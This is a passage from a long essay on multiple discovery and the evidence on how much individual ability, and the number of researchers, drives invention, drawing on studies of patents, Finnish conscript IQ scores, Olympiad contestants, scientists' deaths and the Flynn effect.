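The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his eighteenth-century discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton also took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that a discovery made by one person would usually have been made by others if that person had not made it first.

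Merton thought that other scientists would eventually rediscover whatever a genius had found, but that it would take a considerable number of them, so he didn't conclude that genius was unimportant. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also warns that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians seldom know how many people worked on the same problem as a successful discoverer and failed. If a funding agency avoided duplication by paying only one team, the discovery might not come at all in that period.

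### Chance as a rival explanation

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested these ideas by counting how many people independently arrived at each multiple. In a 1979 study, which he summarises in his *Select Publication Abstracts*, he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the pattern best, followed by the state of the surrounding culture.

Suppose many people each have a small chance of making any potential discovery. If an average of *μ* people make each one, the share made by exactly *k* people follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!. With *μ* equal to one, 37 per cent of potential discoveries are made by nobody, 37 per cent by one person, 18 per cent by two and 8 per cent by three or more. In the historical lists, too, discoveries made by two people far outnumber those made by three or more. Simonton estimates that people miss more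 than a third of the discoveries open to them.

Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, argues that duplicate discoveries involve too few people for determinism to be true. If a discovery were inevitable at a given moment, he reasons, many people should make it, and large groups should be more common than pairs. But people stop looking for something once they know that somebody has found it, so publication limits how many people make the same discovery. Simonton reports that the average interval between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth, which he attributes to faster communication. The groups may therefore be small because news travelled quickly, even if each discovery was very likely.

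The estimate of missed discoveries is even weaker, since nobody can observe them. Simonton ran simulations with different assumptions about communication and success, and they all produced the same pattern of repeated discoveries but different numbers of missed ones.

His objections to the lists themselves are harder to answer. Some entries were not independent inventions. John Dollond patented a lens free of colour distortion in 1758, after learning that Chester Moore Hall had already made one. Other entries, such as the various steam turbines, have little in common except a name. Many were also far from simultaneous. In one study, about a fifth of multiples occurred within a single year, but more than a third spanned a decade or longer. An inventor who is ten years ahead of everyone else has brought the invention forward by ten years, so these cases are poor evidence that individuals don't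 matter.

### Estimating a rate

We can't calculate a rate from a list of multiples, however long, without knowing how many discoveries had only one discoverer. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies that start from a whole population of projects, papers or patents.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Sixty-three per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already anticipated their current work. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

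Structural biology allows a more direct count. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit dates to identify teams that had finished the same structure without seeing each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, so about 5 per cent of projects were in a race and about 2.5 per cent lost one. The scientists they surveyed put the chance of losing between submission and publication much higher, at 27 per cent.

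The figures for patents are far lower. Until 2013 US law favoured the first inventor over the first applicant, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 interferences from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares this with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent. But both rivals had to have applied, so the figure leaves out anyone who gave up on hearing that somebody else was ahead. Clancy also derives an upper estimate of 8 per cent of patents per decade from how often examiners rejected an application because an earlier patent already covered the invention. He puts little weight on this estimate because some of the later applicants may have been adapting inventions they knew about.

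Michaël Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that other authors habitually cite together in the same bracket, and found 10,927. That is a tiny share, but the method can detect a pair only if both papers have several citations, so it is more useful for studying multiples than for counting them.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, published in June 2025, gives a very different picture. Potter examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 listed in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found some parallel effort for 105 of them, or 55 per cent. For 72, or 38 per cent, at least two people succeeded or came close. The 55 per cent figure uses a loose definition of parallel effort, which includes plausible designs that nobody built, such as Lilienfeld's transistor, and serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's work on making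 ammonia. The 38 per cent figure includes stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another.

Potter often had to judge from incomplete histories whether inventors had worked independently. Thomas Hancock developed his process for hardening rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, so the two inventions were clearly not independent. In many other cases nobody knows what one inventor had heard about another, and Potter generally accepted historians' claims that inventors had worked independently.

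Even so, Potter found no parallel effort for about 85 of the inventions. The legal scholar Mark Lemley had claimed in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that two or more teams produced almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Potter's count supports Lemley's doubts about lone inventors, but not a claim that broad.

### Why major inventions have more inventors

Much of the gap between 2.5 and 38 per cent probably comes from the choice of inventions. Potter looked only at historically important ones, and important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, the projects with the highest scientific potential draw the most entrants, and Stein (2021) reports the same pattern for protein structures. According to Clancy, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers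 on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

The length of the counting period also matters. Hill and Stein count a race only if the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public, usually within two to six months. Potter's parallel efforts can be decades apart. An annual chance of 2.5 per cent would by itself add up to about 40 per cent over 20 years, which is close to his figure for successes and near-successes. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

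Historians have probably also searched harder for the rivals of famous inventors, especially where companies or countries fought over the credit. If three people independently invented a minor improvement to a loom, at most one is likely to appear in the records.

### How long a replacement would take

These rates give a rough estimate of how long the world would have waited for a discovery if the person who made it had never lived. If the chance of someone else making it is *r* in each year, the share of such discoveries that nobody has made after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. After 20 years, that share is about 60 per cent if the rate is 2.5 per cent a year, and about 12 per cent if it is 10 per cent a year, which Clancy considers possible for important ideas.

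The annual figure could be too high or too low. If a project takes two years, a 2.5 per cent chance of losing per project is only about 1.3 per cent a year, and 78 per cent of discoveries would still be missing after 20 years. But the protein races cover only a few months. If the 2.5 per cent chance applies to about four months, the annual rate is around 7 per cent, and fewer than a quarter would still be missing after 20 years.

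An average also hides large differences between ideas. Suppose one idea in ten is popular, with a 20 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, and the other nine have about half a per cent each. The average is still 2.5 per cent. After 20 years, about 81 per cent of all the ideas would still not have been rediscovered, compared with only about 1 per cent of the popular ones. So most discoveries can depend on one person even if nearly all the important ones have several potential discoverers.

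Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance nobody can see in advance, since few people work on them. Potter thinks this danger may be small, because his list includes inventions like electrical induction, whose value became clear only later, and the overall rate of multiples was still high. But he didn't compare the rate for such inventions with the rate for those that people recognised as important from the start.

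Separated scientific communities provide another check, because their members are less likely to learn of each other's discoveries and abandon their own work. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The researchers also found that before 1914, a typical paper's title was about as similar to titles from future enemy countries as to those from its own country. During the war, the two sides' titles grew less alike each year. Different military needs may explain some of this divergence, but the divergence is hard to reconcile with the idea that each side was bound to make the same discoveries in the same order.

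The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose work Clancy also reviews, found that Soviet mathematicians had developed whole subfields that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he got help from a Soviet colleague. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often once the isolation ended, but the total number of papers and citations changed little. The Americans may already have heard of the most important Soviet results or found them independently, but nobody seems to have checked which.

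Both episodes are mainly evidence about what people chose to study. A community that misses one discovery because it is working on something else may make a different discovery of equal value, so the overall rate of progress need not fall.

### Replaceable by whom?

If Gray or somebody else would have produced a telephone within a year, then Bell brought it forward by at most a year. The same reasoning applies to every invention with a close rival, so individual inventors have probably changed the dates of many major inventions very little. But the rivals were all human, so these cases don't show what a far more capable inventor could have done. Similarly, if ten good club players find the same move in a chess position, any one of them would have been enough to find it, but a grandmaster might still have seen a much better one.

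The time a far more capable inventor could have saved depends on how long the invention had been possible before anyone made it. As in the simple formula for late inventions, if *n* people each have a small annual chance *p* of success, the first success comes on average about 1/(*np*) years after the last prerequisite exists. The second comes on average about 1/((*n* − 1)*p*) years after the first. When *n* is large, these two averages are almost equal, so a short gap between the first two successes suggests that the wait for the first was also short and that even a perfect inventor could have saved little time.

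The chance of success often rises late, when a war or a new market draws people to the problem. Several people may then find, almost simultaneously, something that had been within reach for decades. The maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser, seems to be an example. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that the maser's scientific and technological predecessors had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Yet Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea independently in Moscow, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1964. Someone counting multiples would conclude that the maser was invented about as soon as it could have been, though an abler physicist might have had the idea much earlier.

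To learn anything about a far more capable inventor, we also need to know when each invention's last prerequisite appeared. Potter's separate assessment with Claude is therefore more relevant than his count of multiples. It found that most major inventions could not have come much earlier.

Multiples are better evidence about the value of having more inventors than about the value of having more capable ones. In the Poisson model, when each target receives one hit on average (*μ* = 1), people make 63 per cent of the possible discoveries. Twice as many people of the same ability make 86 per cent, which is only 37 per cent more discoveries, an elasticity of a little under one half. If each target receives only 0.03 hits on average, duplication is rare and doubling the number of people nearly doubles the discoveries. Crowded problems therefore gain proportionally much less from extra people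 than neglected ones do. This calculation assumes a fixed set of targets, whereas real discoveries open up new ones. An inventor of far greater ability might also hit targets that nobody else can, however many people try.

### Does technology follow a fixed path?

Some writers treat multiples as evidence for technological determinism, here meaning the view that technology follows a largely fixed path whatever individuals do. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a version of it in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that the steam mill had to come after the hand mill, because each stage of technology depends on the knowledge and manufacturing skill of the one before. As evidence, he cited simultaneous invention, the absence of great leaps in technology (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700), and the fact that people can often predict the next steps.

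The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, made a stronger claim in a 2025 essay, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. As evidence, they cite multiples and similarities between civilisations that developed without contact. Spain and Aztec Mexico, for example, both had cities and intensive farming when they met. The founders conclude that people can't choose to build AI that assists workers without also building AI that replaces them.

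But isolated civilisations provide counterexamples too. Ogburn thought people had probably invented the wheel only once, and he couldn't explain why. Archaeologists have since found small wheeled figures from ancient Mexico but no carts, so people there evidently had the idea but didn't put it to practical use.

Simonton adds that two versions of the same invention can have very different effects. He argues that Newton's calculus was so awkward that it held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century. Modern classes teach Leibniz's version. Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly people define an invention. Farming, for example, appeared in many places, but no two grew the same crops with the same tools and methods.

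Even if determinists are right that technologies arrive in a fixed order, they could arrive at many different speeds. The steam mill may have to follow the hand mill, but a far more capable inventor might get from one to the other in decades instead of many centuries. The founders of Mechanize similarly think people can still decide whether to hasten automation. But Heilbroner's reasons for a fixed order also imply some limit on the pace, because a society has to build up the manufacturing skill for each new stage, and that takes workshops and practice as well as ideas.

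## Measuring how much more the ablest people invent

Nobody measured the ability of the people who raced to invent the telephone or the maser, so counts of multiples can't show how much difference ability makes. A more direct test is to measure people's ability while they are young and count what they later invent or publish. If ability is the main driver of progress, the ablest should produce far more than the rest, and the gap should persist among people with similar schooling, money and colleagues.

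Scientific output is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*², so for every hundred people who publish one paper, only one publishes ten. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, argued in 1957 that this is because publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, from choosing a good problem to persisting through revisions, and a scientist's output is proportional to the product of these abilities. Someone 50 per cent better at each would then publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸).

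Merton had another explanation, which he called the Matthew effect. Scientists who do well early get better posts, equipment and students, which help them do still better. Both processes produce the same lopsided pattern of output, so to tell them apart, researchers have to measure ability before careers begin.

### Army test scores and patents in Finland

Most Finnish men do military service at about 20, and all conscripts take a two-hour intelligence test. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) matched the scores of 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984 with European patent records and with census data on their parents. By 2013, 4,754 of them, or 1.3 per cent, had become inventors. The researchers used the part of the test in which people complete visual patterns, because schooling seems to affect it least. They converted the scores to the usual IQ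 scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of men score between 85 and 115.

Men at the very top of the IQ scale were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that the researchers' model explained, compared with 16 per cent for parents' education and 2 per cent for parents' income. But the model explained only 1.7 per cent of the total variation in who became an inventor, and IQ accounted for about 0.8 per cent of the total.

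This share is tiny partly because inventors are rare. Suppose that one man in twenty has a 5 per cent chance of inventing and everyone else has a 1 per cent chance. Men in the first group are five times as likely to invent, yet being in that group explains only about 0.6 per cent of the variation, because most men in both groups never invent anything. So ability can have a large effect on the rate of invention even if it explains little of the variation. The small share does show that IQ is a very poor guide to which individuals will invent.

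The men's own education was a much stronger predictor. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the chance of inventing before and after Aghion and colleagues accounted for education.

| Characteristic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IQ in the top 5 per cent (compared with slightly below average) | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Father with a doctorate (compared with basic schooling) | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Father's income in the top 5 per cent (compared with the lowest fifth) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
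| Master's degree in science or engineering (compared with basic schooling) | – | 10.4 |
| Doctorate in science or engineering (compared with basic schooling) | – | 22.5 |

Adding education to the model cut IQ's share of the explained variation from 66 to 2 per cent. Ability still matters, because clever people are more likely to get degrees, and IQ was the best predictor of who earned a master's. The 3.5-point figure includes the part of the effect that works through education, while the 1.6-point figure is for men with the same education. Neither figure shows how much of the benefit of a doctorate comes from the training and how much from the interests of people who choose to do one.

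The researchers also compared 82,054 brothers born within three years of each other, who share a home and many genes. A brother in the top 5 per cent still had a 3.2-point advantage, so family background can't explain much of the link between IQ and invention. The result disappeared when they compared only brothers born in the same year, but few such men were inventors.

The model estimates that 2.8 times as many men would become inventors if every man had an IQ in the top tenth. This assumes employers would have research jobs for them all, and a shortage of such jobs is the kind of limit in dispute. The estimate also counts inventors rather than measuring progress, although the researchers found similar patterns when they used patent counts or citations to a man's best patent.

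### How much depends on family background

Ability seems to produce more inventions when people also have other advantages. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the Finnish researchers compare two sons of poor fathers, one of average IQ and one in the top 5 per cent. Giving both a rich father would raise the clever son's chance of inventing by more than three times as much as the average son's. The pattern appears even in Finland, where university is free.

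In *Parental Education and Invention*, a larger study of 1.45 million Finns, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) tried to establish whether parents' education causes children to invent or merely accompanies something else that does. They used the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19, which affects who goes to university but should have little direct effect on what their children do decades later. They found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly increased a child's chance of inventing, and that the effect weakened after Finland moved all children into comprehensive schools. In the same data, 1.2 per cent of men were inventors but only 0.15 per cent of women. Men and women have nearly the same average IQ, so something else must explain most of that eightfold gap.

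The economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found similar patterns in American tax and patent records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention between richer and poorer children. Exposure to inventors also seemed to matter. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular technology were more likely to invent in that technology, and girls were more likely to invent if they grew up near female inventors. General ability can't easily explain why a child would later patent in one technology rather than another.

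These findings support Howes's claim that people pick up the habit of invention from others. They also mean that simple comparisons between inventors and other people overstate the effect of ability, because inventors tend to have had other advantages as well.

### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

Researchers can use the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, to compare people of exceptional ability. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their later degrees, papers and prizes in mathematics.

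Higher scorers did better on every measure. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications, 4.3 per cent more citations and a one-percentage-point increase in the share who earned a doctorate in mathematics. Scores on the hardest problems were the best predictors. A gold medallist with a mathematics doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, as a graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme. The comparison leaves out gold medallists who never took a mathematics doctorate. It is also based on very few winners, roughly ten, or 0.2 per cent of the contestants.

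Prizes also exaggerate differences in contribution, because a mathematician who falls just short of the winner gets nothing. Differences in ordinary publications were much smaller. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter more for exceptional research than for routine work. If so, and if a few exceptional results drive most progress, counting papers would understate the value of ability.

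Olympiad contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than those from high-income countries with the same scores. A difference of about 12 points in Olympiad score, more than a standard deviation among the contestants, is associated with an equally large gap in publications. Poorer universities and the need to earn money sooner may explain much of the gap between countries. But contestants from poor countries may also have trained harder, in which case they would be less able than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, or they may have cared less about mathematics for its own sake.

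The researchers don't claim that the scores measure inborn ability, which they couldn't separate from practice. Ability also counts for more in mathematics than in most fields, since a mathematician needs no furnace, clinical trial or customer. Even there, circumstances made a large difference among some of the world's ablest teenagers.

### What happens when outstanding researchers disappear

If outstanding researchers are hard to replace, their fields should suffer when they die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a computer program to group papers by subject, identified 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked, and compared each with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived.

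After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, while other researchers published 8.6 per cent more. These other researchers were mostly newcomers from other fields. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, and seldom because the stars controlled grants or journals.

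The researchers left the stars' own papers out of every count, so the results don't show that stars add nothing. The average star had published 138 papers, and the counts don't reflect the loss of those they would have written had they lived. Other fields may also have lost the work that newcomers brought to these fields. Graff Zivin told Inverse that the team was not saying stars are bad for science, and called them "very good" for it.

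The fall in collaborators' output was measured within a single field, so it counts collaborators who changed subject as losses. In an earlier study of 112 deaths, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that co-authors' total output, adjusted for quality, fell by only 5 to 8 per cent.

The Nazi government removed many more scientists at once. From 1933 it dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including nearly a fifth of Germany's mathematics professors. The University of Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centres of mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals in several studies because the academics were not dismissed for poor research.

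In *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that doctoral students in the damaged mathematics departments had worse careers. A one-standard-deviation fall in the quality of a department's professors cut a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that established scientists who kept their posts did no worse after losing colleagues from their department, even excellent ones. Outstanding scientists may therefore matter more to the people they train than to their departmental colleagues.

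Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. This suggests that scientists were a scarcer input than equipment, at least for the small-scale science of the time. But the departments lost manpower, experience and teaching as well as ability. Many of the dismissed scientists also resumed work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American patenting rose by 31 per cent in the research fields of German Jewish émigré chemists.

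The deaths and dismissals show what happens when the people who remain must work without a very able human. Nobody can observe what would have happened if someone far more capable had arrived.

### A century of rising test scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In a 2015 review of data on nearly four million people in 31 countries, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek estimated that scores rose by 2.8 IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013, or about 29 points. The Finnish model predicts 2.8 times as many inventors if every Finnish man had a top-tenth IQ, which would raise the average by about 26 points. If the relationship also held over time, rising scores alone should have roughly tripled the share of people who invent.

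Flynn did not believe the rise in IQ scores could be a rise in intelligence. Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. By 1952 standards, about a quarter of the later conscripts would have had IQs above 130, compared with about 2 per cent in 1952. Flynn argued in 1987 that so many gifted people should have brought a cultural renaissance, but he found no sign of one, and Dutch patenting had fallen.

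Several later findings support his doubts. Scores rose most on abstract puzzles such as completing patterns, and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. General intelligence, or *g*, is the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do well or badly on all kinds of mental test. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013) found that scores had risen somewhat less on the tests that measure *g* best. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) showed that the same test did not measure quite the same abilities in different generations, so a one-point gain over time need not mean the same thing as a one-point difference between two people of the same age. Flynn came to think that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which is a real skill but narrower than intelligence.

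Other researchers think at least part of the gain is real, since children became healthier, better fed and better educated. Even so, the gain may have gone mostly to people who were unlikely to invent anyway. Thomas Teasdale and David Owen (1989) found that the rise among Danish conscripts came mostly from fewer low scores, while the share of very high scorers hardly changed. Patterns differ between countries, but where scores rose as they did in Denmark, the number of likely inventors would have grown little.

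The Flynn effect is therefore a natural experiment that provides only weak evidence about ability. If the gains were mostly in test-taking skills, ability did not increase. If they were gains in intelligence, they coincided with large increases in schooling and research spending, and research productivity still fell in many fields. The gains are, however, a reason not to assume that an IQ point represents the same amount of inventive ability in every generation. Aghion and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each year's conscripts separately.

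### The claim that intelligence has been falling

Michael Woodley argues that general intelligence has been falling even as IQ scores rose (the Flynn effect), and that this explains a falling rate of innovation. The physicist Jonathan Huebner had counted important innovations per year, divided by world population, and found a peak in 1873. In a 2012 paper, Woodley estimated the genetic component of Western intelligence. His estimate rose until 1850 and then fell, because less educated people began to have more children. Its correlation with Huebner's series was about 0.87 across 56 decades.

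Such a correlation is weak evidence that one thing causes the other, because any two series that rise smoothly for four centuries and then fall will be closely correlated, and neighbouring decades are not independent observations. Woodley also assumed the shape of the intelligence series from records of who had children, since nobody took intelligence tests in 1500. Critics of Huebner pointed out that his result depends on which innovations a historian chose to list. Most of the twentieth century's population growth also took place in countries with few laboratories, which lowers the worldwide number of innovations per person without making any inventor less productive.

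In 2013 Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Raegan Murphy offered a more direct measurement. People with quick reactions tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and Francis Galton recorded faster times among Victorian visitors to his London laboratory than those in modern studies. The researchers inferred a fall of 13 or 14 IQ points since the 1880s. Yulia Dodonova and Yury Dodonov replied that the studies had used different instruments and procedures, and that delays in modern equipment could account for much of the difference.

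Geneticists have since looked for the decline in DNA. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that genetic variants associated with longer education became slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They estimated that this might lower average IQ by 0.04 points per decade, or perhaps 0.3 if the variants they couldn't detect followed the same trend. Even at the higher rate, average IQ would drop only 3 points in a century, far too little to explain the fall in innovation that Woodley describes.

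### Chimpanzees and humans

All these comparisons are between humans. The only known case of a much larger difference in ability is between humans and other apes, and Yudkowsky relies on it heavily. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but humans have landed on the Moon. He thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works, not its size. He also notes that John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person of his time, was far more than twice as productive in science as an average person then, but didn't have a brain twice as large.

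Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that the benefits of better thinking did not fall off quickly. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a little more thought had stopped being useful, brains could have shrunk as they became more efficient, which would have saved energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing. He admits that we can learn little from this about how large the benefits were. Evolution also selects for surviving offspring, so the argument would work equally well if people had used their larger brains mainly to find allies and outwit rivals.

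The usual reply is that much of human technology comes from accumulated culture. Each engineer who helped people reach the Moon had learned from thousands of earlier people. Yudkowsky sets out this objection himself. Humans are more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, so whatever part of our technology is due to numbers or writing is not due to better brains. Learning to pass knowledge on may also have been a threshold that a species can cross only once, in which case an even better brain would not bring another jump of the same size.

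Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others and understanding what others intended. The result fits the cultural explanation, though it may partly reflect the children's age, since they were still years away from the reasoning that separates adult humans from chimpanzees.

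Yudkowsky answers that the two causes work together. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably not understand linear algebra even after a million years. He also sees no reason why a species as young as ours should already have crossed every important threshold. Humans may be only slightly past the point where knowledge starts to accumulate, and minds that could copy themselves and share complete skills would be much further past it.

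People with essentially modern skeletons have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time they used stone tools that changed very slowly. A mind far beyond a chimpanzee's evidently made technology possible without making it advance quickly. But a modern inventor with a similar advantage would start with libraries, laboratories and factories, so the early delay may not recur. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that greater ability can make possible what a lesser mind cannot do, but we can't use it to estimate how much such an inventor would speed up technology over a few decades.

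### Why the results don't extend far beyond the human range

Comparisons among scientists can make ability seem less important than it is, because universities have already selected able people. Statisticians call this range restriction. If a trait varies little within a group, it can't explain much of the difference in their results, just as height predicts little about performance among professional basketball players.

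Suppose ability and inventive output have a correlation of *r* in the whole population, and a group's spread of ability is a fraction *u* of the population's. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it, the correlation within the group is *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). In the top 5 per cent of a normal distribution, *u* is about 0.37, so a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population shrinks to about 0.21 in that group. But the slope of the line, the extra output from each extra unit of ability, stays the same. A weak correlation among professors therefore doesn't mean that greater ability has stopped helping.

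Some psychologists have claimed that above an IQ of about 120, extra intelligence makes no difference to creative achievement. The Olympiad results count against such a low ceiling, since scores still predicted output among contestants already selected for national teams. So does a long-running American study of gifted children, in which David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues found that even within the top 1 per cent in mathematics at age 13, the highest scorers later obtained more patents than the lowest.

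This trend may not continue above the human range. In the Finnish model, raising everyone to the top tenth in IQ, which would raise the average by about 1.75 standard deviations, would multiply the number of inventors by 2.8. Suppose we treat this as a rate of invention and extend it to a mind ten standard deviations above average. If each standard deviation adds the same amount, that mind invents about 11 times as much as the average person. If each multiplies the rate by the same factor, it invents about 375 times as much. If the benefits stop just beyond the human range, it invents perhaps five or six times as much. All three curves can fit the human data reasonably well.

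The IQ scale also stops being meaningful at extreme scores. IQ measures how a person ranks among other people. A score ten standard deviations above average would be rarer than one person among all the humans who have ever lived, so nobody can say what such a mind could do. Yudkowsky suggests that one sign of extrapolating too far is that everyone picks a different comparison and finds it obvious.

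Extrapolating from comparisons between human inventors could overestimate the effect of ability. A limit that hardly affects humans may stop a far more capable inventor, as in the hypothetical laboratory that could run only twelve experiments a month, and we could not detect that limit by comparing humans.

It could also underestimate the effect, because all human inventors share certain limits. They need sleep, take two decades or more to train, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Nobody can measure the effect of removing such a limit by comparing people who all have it. Similarly, a biologist who knew only chimpanzees might find that the cleverest ones caught twice as many termites as the others. The biologist could extrapolate from this that a mind as capable as a human's would catch many more termites, but not that it could build spacecraft.

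## Measuring what more minds have bought

Comparisons between individuals cover only the human range of ability, but the number of people doing research has varied far more. American research effort grew about 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, and the world has more than a thousand times as many people as at the end of the last ice age. If thought is the main limit on progress, increases this large should have made innovation much faster. Whether they did is hard to check, because some of the usual measures of the rate of innovation show it rising and others don't.

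### Measures of innovation and their biases

Patents are the easiest inventions to count, because patent offices record and date each one. But patent law changes, firms keep some inventions secret, and a simple count gives a trivial patent the same weight as the transistor. Researchers often weight each patent by how many later patents cite it, but Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, point out that American patents have listed citations consistently only since 1947. Bell's 1876 telephone patent had only ten citations by 2018, fewer than the eleven for a five-year-old's patent on a way of swinging on a swing. Some of those eleven came from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

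Kelly and colleagues used the text of more than nine million American patents instead. Their program gives a word more weight if few earlier patents contained it. "Alternating current" therefore counts heavily in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, although thousands of later patents repeat the phrase. The program then compares each patent with those filed in the five years before it and those filed afterwards. A patent ranks highly if it differs from the earlier ones and resembles the later ones, and the top tenth count as breakthroughs. About 250 famous patents rank at the 74th percentile on average, though those for pasteurisation and Morse code fall in the bottom fifth. The researchers warn that if a field starts to patent more, as software did, its early patents will look influential.

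Lists of notable inventions, such as the one Huebner used, have a different bias. They tend to undercount recent inventions, because historians may need decades to recognise which ones mattered.

Economists often prefer total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital can't explain. It reflects what inventions do for the economy, but it also changes when firms reorganise, markets become less competitive or people are slow to adopt something new. Measures of a single technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, are much more precise. However, people choose to plot measures that have improved steadily, and few plot those that have not, such as the speed of airliners.

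| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| Notable innovations per head of world population (Huebner) | Peak in 1873, then decline |
| American patents per head of population (Huebner) | Peak in 1915, which later patenting has since overtaken |
| Breakthrough patents (Kelly and colleagues) | Waves in the mid- to late nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980 |
| American total factor productivity | Slower growth since about 1970, apart from a revival around 1996–2004 |
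| Transistors per chip | Doubling about every two years from 1971 to at least 2014 |

The economist Robert Gordon uses productivity figures to argue that nothing since 1970 compares with electricity and the car. According to Poets&Quants' *Kellogg's Papanikolaou breakthrough innovations are alive and well* (2019), Kelly, Papanikolaou and their colleagues agree that productivity growth has slowed, but still consider the current wave of innovation comparable to earlier booms. They measure how much inventions have influenced later inventions, while Gordon measures what inventions have done for output.

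### Larger populations and better technology

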